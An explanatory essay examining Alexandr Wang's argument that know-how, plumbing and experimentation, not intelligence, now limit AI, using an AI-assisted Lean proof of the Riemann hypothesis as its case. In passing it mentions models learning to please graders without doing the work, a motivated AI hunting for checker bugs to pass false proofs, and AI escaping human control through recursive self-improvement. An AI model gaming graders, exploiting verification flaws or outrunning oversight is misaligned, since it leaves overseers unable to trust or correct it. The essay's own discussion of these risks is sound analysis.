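# Alexandr Wang's argument that raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck for AI

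## What did Alexandr Wang publish, and what must a reader know first?

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On Sunday 22 November 2026 he posted an essay on the social network X, titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", about what still keeps AI from outdoing people in every field. He wrote that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how ...", as quoted in the magazine Fortune by Lichtenberg in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), in the New Indian Express, paraphrased the claim more softly, saying that the barriers were "increasingly" those other things rather than "raw intelligence". The word "raw" is useful because "intelligence" on its own can mean almost anything, and much of the disagreement over Wang's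 claim is about what people include in it.

### Wang and his position

Wang founded the data company Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was 19, and dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run it. Scale sold human labour to AI developers. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes workers drawing boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them. Once chatbots became popular, Scale moved into language models, helping developers refine their training data and test the results. It claimed the developers of every leading model as customers.

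Almost anyone can mark a dog in a photo, but the newer business needed people who knew a field such as tax law or organic chemistry well enough to judge answers about it. Scale therefore recruited graduates and working professionals, largely through a subsidiary named Outlier, to write problems, sample answers and corrections in their own subjects. Such data is one way to get a profession's know-how into a model, so Wang spent years selling a partial solution to one of the shortages his essay names.

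In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang, who kept his seat on Scale's board. According to Meta's biography page, *Alexandr Wang*, he became the company's first chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds its Muse models.

He had written about superintelligence before he took the job, so the idea that it might be close was not new to him when he wrote the November essay. Earlier in 2025 he published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper proposes building more AI chips at home, keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other bad actors, and deterring rival states from racing to build superintelligence by making it clear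 that others would sabotage the attempt.

Wang has interests on more than one side of this question. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, most of it driven by AI infrastructure. That spending is easier to defend if superintelligence is near. If models lack know-how, Scale's business becomes more valuable, and Meta owns almost half of Scale. The argument that a model's intelligence is no longer the bottleneck also suits Meta because its competitors have stronger models. On the other hand, Wang praised an achievement by one of those competitors, and warning that humanity may lose control of the technology is an unusual way to promote it. His interests don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to give his word alone less weight than measurements by people who gain nothing from the result.

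### From the proof to the follow-up

The essay responded to news from two days earlier. On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. On 21 November, the volunteer communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some press reports missed this, and *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) still described the work as unchecked on 23 November.

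Wang's essay appeared on the 22nd. Critics read it as an announcement that the laboratories were about to hand society over to machines, and Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable". *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) dates his reply to Monday the 23rd. Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse models by months, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people. Faisal notes that the essay itself does not call for a halt.

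### How a current model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers begin with random weights and an enormous collection of text and computer code. The function takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It then receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

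This stage is called pretraining. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming them in. It ends up with broad knowledge of what people have written down, but much patchier knowledge of what they didn't or couldn't write down.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers correct that with a shorter round of training on sample answers and on people's ratings of the model's own answers. Much of the expert data from companies such as Scale is used in this round.

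The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works most smoothly on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can easily verify. Suppose the model writes sixteen solutions to a programming problem that comes with a set of tests, and four solutions pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failed one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then makes every step of the successful attempts somewhat more likely and every step of the failed ones somewhat less likely. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need a large supply of tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

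No person has to show the model how to solve the problem. Over many rounds, it develops habits that help it succeed, such as working through intermediate steps, checking a result, or dropping an approach that has stalled. Writing a Lean proof is a fully checkable task, since the checker either accepts the proof or rejects it. The quality of a legal strategy can't be checked this way. Developers can use human graders or other models to judge such work, but those graders cost more or make more mistakes, and a model can learn to get high scores from a grader without doing the job well.

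The trained model is still a function that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To make it do things, developers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and runs its steps. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The scaffold opens the file, adds the contents to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model, which makes its next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps in this way, using tools and responding to the results.

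Researchers often summarize what an agent can do by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. They measure task length by how long a skilled person takes, so an agent may need only ten minutes for a four-hour task. An agent with a four-hour time horizon fails at half of such tasks, so no one can rely on it for them.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed after training, which matters a good deal for Wang's claim. An employee who does a job for a year gets better at it without anybody planning it. Unless the developer trains the model again, an agent ends the year with the same weights it started with, and whatever it has "learned" about the job is in notes that the scaffold saved and feeds back in.

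### One job, taken apart

An AI agent might have to close a wholesale company's monthly accounts. For October, that means making sure the books are complete and correct so that managers can see whether the company made money. An accountant doing this compares the ledger with the bank statement, adds costs whose bills haven't arrived yet, looks into anything strange and gets somebody senior to sign.

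Raw intelligence is a model's general ability to reason and solve problems, apart from its knowledge of a field and the tools it has. Suppose a ledger and a bank statement differ by 270 euros because somebody entered a payment of 1,520 as 1,250. A clever outsider could find the error by reasoning, given enough time. An experienced bookkeeper would notice at once that 270 is divisible by nine and look for two swapped digits, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

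The bookkeeper's trick is know-how, the working knowledge of a field that lets a practitioner get a task right. This trick is in textbooks, and a strong model could also derive it on the spot, so intelligence can sometimes replace know-how with some extra work. Much know-how is harder to replace. For example, accountants are good at judging which discrepancies need a phone call and which will resolve themselves by next month, but they are bad at explaining those judgments. An essay in Turing Post cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the general point in 1966 that people know more than they can put into words.

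Context means the facts about a particular task, user or organisation that a model needs to do the work. Even the best accountant in the country would struggle without it in her first month at this company. She would not know that the haulage firm always sends its bills a week late, or that the finance director decided in September to book the new warehouse roof as an investment. However intelligent and skilled she is, someone has to tell her these things.

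Next, the agent needs access to the company's accounts. The bank's website requires a code from a phone, half of the receipts are scans in a shared mailbox, and the accounting software lets only two named employees post an entry. These are all part of the plumbing, which is the software, tools, data access and permissions that connect a model to the work. The scaffold is also part of the plumbing, but most of the plumbing belongs to the customer. Some of it is deliberately inconvenient, since a company has good reasons to restrict who can alter its ledger.

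Now suppose the company wants to close its books sooner by estimating the haulage bills instead of waiting for them. To find out whether the estimates are good enough, it has to try the method and compare each estimate with the bill that arrives later, because thinking harder won't settle the question. This is experimentation, which means learning by trying things and observing the results, in a computer, a laboratory or the world. If past delivery records are in order, an agent can test the method on three years of old data in an afternoon. Otherwise each trial takes a month, however clever the agent is.

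These ingredients are not sharply distinct. A note that the haulage firm bills late is context at this company, while the habit of asking a new client which suppliers bill late is know-how. Wang's quoted list has three items and does not include context, but Sola (2026) includes it with tools and data when he retells the essay for French readers in *La superintelligence arrive*.

### Bottleneck, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement

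A bottleneck is the factor that would raise output most if improved. Suppose a company takes eight days to close its books, with one day spent on analysis, two on collecting documents and signatures, and five on waiting for haulage bills. An agent that halves the analysis time saves half a day, while halving the wait saves two and a half days, so waiting is the bottleneck. If the company eliminates the wait, collecting documents and signatures becomes the bottleneck.

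The claim that intelligence is not the bottleneck therefore compares intelligence with other factors. More intelligence might still help, and whether it does may vary by job. A smarter agent might also have thought to estimate the haulage bills, which would have removed a delay that seemed unrelated to intelligence. Identifying the bottleneck therefore requires changing one factor, holding the others fixed, and seeing how the output changes, because a list of what went wrong is not enough.

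Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best people in practically every field, though usage varies. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) describes Wang's version as AI that surpasses top humans in science, problem-solving and technology. O'Brien treats the word as Meta's name for what rivals call artificial general intelligence, which many people take to mean only AI on a par with humans. Giella also quotes Wang as writing of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a far higher standard that Wang did not say how to measure. The hardest part of any of these definitions to meet is "every field", because a machine could beat all mathematicians and still be a poor accountant.

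In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Sola lists the steps: writing code, analysing experiments, proposing new model designs, testing hypotheses and finding errors, then repeating the process with the improved system. Using an AI model to write code faster is not recursive self-improvement if people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

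A closed loop isn't necessarily fast, either. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to build. If each generation cuts the time for the next by a fifth, the following ones take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If improvements instead become so much harder to find that each generation takes a tenth longer than the last, the following ones take 13.2, 14.5 and 16.0 months. AI does all the research in both cases. The outcome depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how much of each cycle is spent on things a better researcher can't speed up, such as waiting for chips or for a long training run to finish.

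## How does his argument run from step to step?

Wang started with mathematics, as Sola notes, and rated the new proof very highly. He wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis", and that "an alien mind that we don't understand" had helped with the discovery, as Lichtenberg reports. Sunil (2026), in the American Bazaar's *Meta AI chief warns of potential loss of human control*, adds that in Wang's view the breakthrough dwarfed any human achievement in "sheer intellectual might". He then moved to the claim that superintelligence is close. The press quoted only parts of the essay and paraphrased some steps, so the wording of those steps may not be his.

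### Wang's words and the reporters' words

Wang's central sentence is about obstacles, and most readers saw only a fragment of it. Lichtenberg quotes Wang as writing that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence", but doesn't include what they are obstacles to. In its report for The New Indian Express, the news agency ANI describes them as barriers to AI surpassing human capabilities. That is a paraphrase, though a plausible one. It matters which goal Wang meant. A hospital may be unable to use a model because the model can't access patient records, but that doesn't show whether the model would outperform the hospital's best doctor once it had them.

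None of these three reports quotes Wang on what held earlier models back. The words "no longer" imply that a lack of intelligence was once an obstacle, but not that it was the only one. Earlier models may not have been clever enough to use good tools, or they may have lacked intelligence, know-how and tools, and happened to gain intelligence first.

He is also more confident about the obstacles, which he states without qualification, than about technical progress. Sunil quotes him as writing that "the scientific and technical problems on capability progress are likely solved". If the scientific problems are solved, it is a little odd that he still lists experimentation as an obstacle. The charitable reading is that laboratories now know the method for building a capable model but still need trial and error to apply it to each new field.

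Wang is confident again about AI research. Lichtenberg quotes him as writing that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough" to take over all of it. "Going to be" suggests that they aren't intelligent enough yet. If so, Wang still expects to need more intelligence in at least one field, the one that matters most to his argument. He may just have phrased it loosely.

### The argument in four steps

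Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so machine intelligence has reached the human peak.
2. Over the past two years models have made large gains in coding, in cyber work (finding security flaws in software, to exploit or repair them) and as agents, so they are becoming useful in one field after another.
3. What still keeps AI from surpassing people is know-how, plumbing and experimentation, not intelligence.
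4. AI will therefore surpass people across fields before long, and models will be able to automate AI research.

Wang's praise for the proof, his list of obstacles and his prediction about AI research are in his own words. ANI only paraphrases his point that two years of gains showed models becoming more useful across different areas of work. It quotes no sentence that connects those gains with the obstacles, so that link is a guess at his reasoning.

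Wang also applied the argument directly to AI research, without going through coding or cyber work. According to Sunil, he took the proof as a sign that models would become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves. But a model can be intelligent enough for a job and still be unable to do it. Wang's list of obstacles applies to AI research too, because the field has its own unwritten know-how, needs access to scarce chips, and runs some experiments that take weeks.

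Someone could reply on his behalf that only AI research has to be automated first, because automated researchers could then work on the remaining obstacles, for example by finding ways for models to pick up know-how on the job. This would strengthen the argument, but it would also make the argument depend on the automation of AI research, which is at least as bold a claim as the ones it would support.

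Even with all four steps, the conclusion follows only if three further things are true. Intelligence shown in mathematics has to carry over to other fields. The remaining obstacles have to be overcome quickly. And the gains of the past two years must have come from giving models know-how and tools, because otherwise they aren't evidence that know-how and tools are what's missing.

### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

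Some skill at writing proofs may well carry over to other work, because the same general-purpose model also writes code and answers legal questions, and the reasoning habits it learned in training are useful almost anywhere. But formal proofs can be fully checked, so developers can train a model on them far more easily than on most other work.

It also depends on what "carry over" means. It could mean that the same model that proved the theorem would be just as strong in law or chemistry once it had the facts and the tools. Or it could mean that the same kind of training would produce a model that is strong in law if a lab applied it to law.

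In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that the training methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that "make AI better at making AI" unfortunately falls into that category.

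If Yudkowsky is right, Wang's step from mathematics to AI research looks fairly good, to the extent that a laboratory can test whether a new model is better than the old one, but his step from mathematics to every field does not, because much work has no definite test. For example, nobody can rerun a merger with a different negotiating strategy and compare the outcomes.

Yudkowsky also addressed the doubt that AI might have been solving just the famous mathematical problems that happened to suit it. He replied that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign to watch for. That is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking within mathematics, but it doesn't rule out that mathematics as a whole suits AI better than most other work.

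Suppose a model that excels at mathematics reasons badly about contracts. A defender of Wang can always answer that the model is intelligent enough and only lacks legal know-how. But if every failure outside mathematics counts as missing know-how, the claim that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck can't be wrong, and it no longer predicts anything. To be testable, the claim has to imply that a model will do well in a new field once somebody supplies the know-how, the tools and the chance to experiment, with no gain in general ability.

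### Would the other obstacles give way quickly?

Wang's comparison with the atomic bomb is awkward for him. Even if the bomb was intellectually easy next to the Riemann hypothesis, as he says, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, still took about three years and two billion dollars in 1940s money, most of it spent on plants for making uranium and plutonium. The physicists had enough intelligence but lacked material, factories and experimental results, which is close to Wang's list of what AI lacks today. The example therefore supports his view that intelligence and the other ingredients are different things, but it also shows that an intellectually easy obstacle can take years to clear.

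Coding is the most encouraging precedent for quick progress, but it may be a poor guide to other fields. Haidar (2026), in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed*, argues that coding agents benefit from decades of tools that developers built for themselves, long before agents existed, to record, test and deploy their work. An agent that changes a program can usually see every earlier version, run the tests within minutes and undo the change if it fails.

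Most professions never built anything similar. Haidar contrasts software with fields whose work digital systems capture less readily. In those fields, somebody still has to build the infrastructure an agent needs. If coding agents took off in two years on top of decades of preparation, the same two-year timeline shouldn't be applied to nursing or construction.

The obvious reply is that plumbing is largely software, and current agents are best at writing software. An agent can connect two databases or write the tests that a company never had. The remaining plumbing should therefore take much less effort than it did in past decades, which is probably the best reason to expect it to go quickly.

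But cheap software solves only some of the problem. Haidar argues that AI-generated workflows can miss local and tacit knowledge that people use but never write down, so an agent has no record to connect to. He also thinks that some human interactions should stay central to the work, and that the people who use a process need the authority to define and change it. Giving them that authority takes time however good the software is, because an organisation has to decide who may change what, and people may reasonably refuse.

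### Two years of gains with two possible causes

If the gains in coding, cyber work and agents are as large as Wang believes, and they came from better tools and more know-how, they would support his view of the obstacles. But developers also released models with more general ability over the same two years. Because intelligence and tools improved together, no one can tell from the gains alone which one caused them, a problem statisticians call confounding.

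In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 20% of a set of programming tasks in 2024, and its successor, with a newer model and a better scaffold, solves 70% in 2026. Those two scores alone don't show how much of the 50-point gain came from each change, so somebody has to run the 2024 model in the 2026 scaffold on the same tasks. If the old model now solves 60%, the better scaffold accounts for 40 of the points and the newer model for the other 10. If it solves only 30%, the scaffold accounts for 10 and the model for 40.

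There might be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose the old model in the new scaffold solves 25%, and the new model in the old scaffold also solves 25%. Each improvement alone adds 5 points, while both together add 50. The other 40 points come from the combination, perhaps because only a fairly intelligent model can make sense of a rich set of tools. Crediting those points to either the model or the scaffold would be arbitrary.

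Training makes know-how even harder to separate from intelligence. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks teaches a model facts about programming, which are know-how, and general habits of working through a problem, which are part of intelligence. Because both are stored in the same weights, swapping scaffolds can separate a model from its tools but not its knowledge from its reasoning ability.

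This matters more than most gaps in the evidence because the gains could count against Wang. If they came mostly from greater intelligence, they suggest that more intelligence helps and that the next increase probably will too. Wang could reply that models lacked enough intelligence until recently and now have enough, which fits well with his phrase "no longer". But then the two years of gains wouldn't show that intelligence has stopped being the bottleneck, and that claim would rest almost entirely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

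### A toy model of four ingredients

How much extra intelligence would help depends on how it combines with the other ingredients. In an illustrative model that isn't Wang's, an AI system scores 9 for intelligence, 3 for know-how, 4 for plumbing and 5 for experimentation, and its output depends on all four.

One possibility is that output equals the lowest score, which is 3, so doubling intelligence to 18 leaves output unchanged. This fits work in which any weak part spoils the whole, such as an audit that is worthless if one source is missing.

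Another possibility is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores. This suits work in which strength in one ingredient partly makes up for weakness in another. The product is 9 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 540, so output is about 4.8. Doubling intelligence from 9 to 18 raises the product to 1,080 and output to about 5.7.

The harmonic mean lies between the two. It is 4 divided by the sum of 1/9, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. It suits work done in stages, where the weakest stage takes the longest but every stage takes some time.

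| Change | Lowest score | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Intelligence doubled to 18 | 3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Know-how doubled to 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Know-how, plumbing and experimentation all raised to 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under the geometric mean, doubling intelligence helps exactly as much as doubling know-how, even though intelligence is already three times as high, so there is no bottleneck unless one of the two is harder to double. Under the other two rules, doubling know-how helps more, and under the lowest-score rule, doubling intelligence doesn't help at all. The results differ widely for a system that is "1000x smarter" (Wang's figure). Its output would still be 3 under the lowest-score rule, but about 27 under the geometric mean.

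In the toy model, even if AI already has enough intelligence to surpass people, more intelligence could still achieve a lot. Suppose the best people score 7. Under the geometric mean, an AI with today's intelligence of 9 would reach that score if the other three ingredients each rose to about 6.5. It would also reach 7 if those three stayed the same and its intelligence rose from 9 to 40.

Wang's sentence about obstacles commits him only to the first of these claims, which is easier to defend. A developer deciding where to spend money also needs to know about the second, and what each kind of improvement costs. If making models more intelligent is much cheaper than collecting know-how one profession at a time, laboratories may sensibly keep spending on intelligence.

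The model's weakest assumption is that the four scores move independently. A more intelligent system can work out some know-how for itself, write some of its own plumbing and get more out of each experiment. Suppose that doubling intelligence also lifts each of the other scores by one point. Output then rises from 3 to 4 even under the lowest-score rule, and the added know-how behind that gain came from the extra intelligence. So a low score for know-how doesn't by itself make extra intelligence useless. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence, so "doubling" it has no exact meaning outside this simplified model.

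### How near is "near"?

In November 2026, the writer Dan Williams distinguished the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, a distinction that fits Wang's conclusion well. Direction is where progress is heading, for example towards AI that outdoes people in more and more fields. Speed is how many years that takes, and scale is how far AI surpasses people and in how much of what they do.

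The proof and the two years of gains are mainly evidence of where AI is heading, not how soon it will get there. Someone could accept both, agree that AI will eventually surpass people in practically every field, and still expect this to take thirty years. In his title, Wang describes superintelligence as "arriving", which is a claim about speed, but the quoted passages give no date. His one reference to time is that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequence. That is a deadline for people's decisions, but the headline on Tahir's (2026) article in The News International turned it into a warning that 2027 could change humanity's future.

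Recent forecasts offer some support for expecting fast progress. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 right up to the announcement, and that as recently as July they had put it in the 2040s. He cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Even so, they were wrong by years, in the direction that favours Wang. But they misjudged how soon AI would solve a hard, checkable problem, while Wang's argument depends on how soon people and machines will overcome obstacles that he says are of another kind.

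Including "every field" makes the timing even harder. If each field needs its own know-how, infrastructure and experiments, AI can't surpass people in practically all of them until it does so in the slow ones. An agent might learn a company's bookkeeping within a year, but a medical trial may need to follow patients for five years.

As for scale, the passages quoted in the press don't support a figure like 1,000 times. An AI that has caught up with the best people in every field might go far beyond them or stay only somewhat ahead, and neither the proof nor the gains in coding can show which will happen.

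### What Wang concludes about control

Wang wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and Giella quotes him as saying it is "equally hard" with a vastly superhuman system. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, paraphrases one reason, that superintelligence could advance research faster than people can understand or monitor. But Wang criticized the industry's "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only open question, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

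In his follow-up after the backlash, Wang added that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". But Sunil notes that Zuckerberg had rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a global slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), complains that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. Wang answered his critics by citing the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's preference about computing power, but these do little to address Mowshowitz's complaint.

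## What does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show about raw intelligence?

Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer an obstacle rests mainly on one theorem about prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, at a rate mathematicians have known since 1896. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln(*x*) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about one in 14 near a million. Adding up those rates for all the numbers up to a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The actual count is 78,498, about 130 fewer.

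The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the count of primes up to *n* can be from the prediction. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the count stays about as close as it would if each number *x* were prime at random with probability 1/ln(*x*). A random count like that would differ from the prediction by at most √*n*, ignoring much smaller factors. For a million, √*n* is 1,000. For a trillion, it is a million, and the actual difference is about 38,000. Counting primes can't prove the hypothesis, though, because it covers every *n*.

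Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function has infinitely many zeros in the complex plane. Under the hypothesis, all of them except some well-understood "trivial" ones lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2. This version agrees with the one about counting primes because each zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to *n*, and the wave's height grows roughly like *n* raised to the power of the zero's first coordinate. A power of 1/2 gives √*n*. A zero with a first coordinate of 7/8 would allow far bigger errors, about 10²¹ instead of 10¹² for *n* = 10²⁴.

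### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Anthropic says an earlier request to Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but produced a related result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered a much bigger advance from OpenAI, a proof that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line, which is the 7/8 case above. Aaronson thinks this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have.

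According to Mowshowitz, the 41-day timeline in Alpöge's announcement starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to zeta.

Alpöge says he supplied the direction. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a toy version of the problem, and he found the full-size setting that resembled the toy version. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

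He gave one example, which needs some background. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, meaning that many of its derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting multiplicity, so if each solution counts as at least 20 zeros, there can be at most 50 solutions.

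The trick needs derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers such as 12. Claude proposed replacing multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he counted tens of such moments.

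Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason to trust his enthusiasm slightly less. But he also had good reason to claim more of the credit for himself, and he credited Claude with the hardest steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* adds that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. If so, a person supplied some of the know-how, namely a sense of which approach was worth pursuing. We can't attribute the whole difference between the failed attempt and the successful one to the guide, though, because OpenAI's October results came out between the two and the model may also have improved.

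### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Even so, the theorem might not mean what people think it means, somebody might have slipped in an extra axiom, or the kernel might have a bug. Aaronson took the last risk seriously, because past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1 and a motivated AI could look for more. He still bet on the proof, partly because several AI results had been retracted, but none that came with a Lean certificate.

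Checks over the following days dealt with all three risks. The Lean community blog reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several kernels by different programmers accepted the proof. Two of those kernels come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. He used Claude Code to run the checks, but the result came from the kernels rather than from Claude, and he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

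On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Alpöge had predicted a massive simplification, "likely immediately". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, gives the reduction as 99.6%. The short version passed six kernels the next day, according to Rubinstein. The first version was therefore about 230 times longer than necessary, and its length is little evidence of how hard the theorem was.

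Computers have checked the proof much more thoroughly than people have understood it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking statements, but relies on the Lean code instead of fully proving any of them. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

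### Not a single lucky case

A model might have stumbled on the one famous problem that happened to suit it. The rest of the autumn makes that very unlikely:

- In September OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, recalls. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A dispute followed over how much credit human mathematicians deserved.
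- On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open questions, 372 by the count of Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*.
- On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described it that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic had its own refutation, and said that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.
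- In late November Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, according to Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*.
- On 4 December, too late for Wang's essay, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported that month that OpenAI's papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and that Lean has checked the main result.

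These results come from at least two companies and several branches of mathematics. The 3-SAT algorithm also partly addresses the worry about Alpöge's role, because a model did the central work without a guide. The missing author names on OpenAI's papers are weaker evidence, since a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one paper had no names because everyone at the company had contributed.

The list doesn't include how many problems OpenAI's models attempted. If they solved 372 out of 400, they are reliable at mathematics, but if they attempted 40,000, they are only occasionally brilliant. Either result would be astonishing, but someone hoping to use the same models in a hospital would want to know their success rate.

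### A clean test of one ingredient

Mathematics comes closer than almost any other field to testing raw intelligence by itself. A number theorist needs no patient records, no laboratory and hardly any permissions. Most of the know-how is in papers and textbooks, which are included in models' pretraining data. Quanta Magazine reports that when an OpenAI model disproved another famous conjecture in May, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that it had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he credited no human with the solution. Lean can settle whether the answer is right. Under these conditions, a model that fails probably wasn't clever enough, and most explanations for success other than intelligence are ruled out.

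Raw intelligence explains most of the proof, but not all of it. The argument uses far more mathematics than Alpöge expected. A model that has read nearly all of number theory has more written know-how than any one person, so some of what looks like superhuman reasoning may come from how much the model has read. This complicates a claim about raw intelligence, although it fits Wang's view that know-how is valuable.

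A reliable checker also makes a model look better than its typical answer. Suppose a system finds a crucial step only once in a thousand tries. In 5,000 independent tries it has a 99.3% chance of finding it at least once, and Lean will pick out the success. A surgeon with the same hit rate would be a menace. The proof therefore tells us about the best a model can do when failures cost nothing, and most jobs depend on what it does the first time. (Checkable tasks are also easier to train on, which gives mathematics a second advantage.)

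The proof relied on existing infrastructure: Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, which has no equivalent in diplomacy. Volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, and experts had vetted its statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge needed it.

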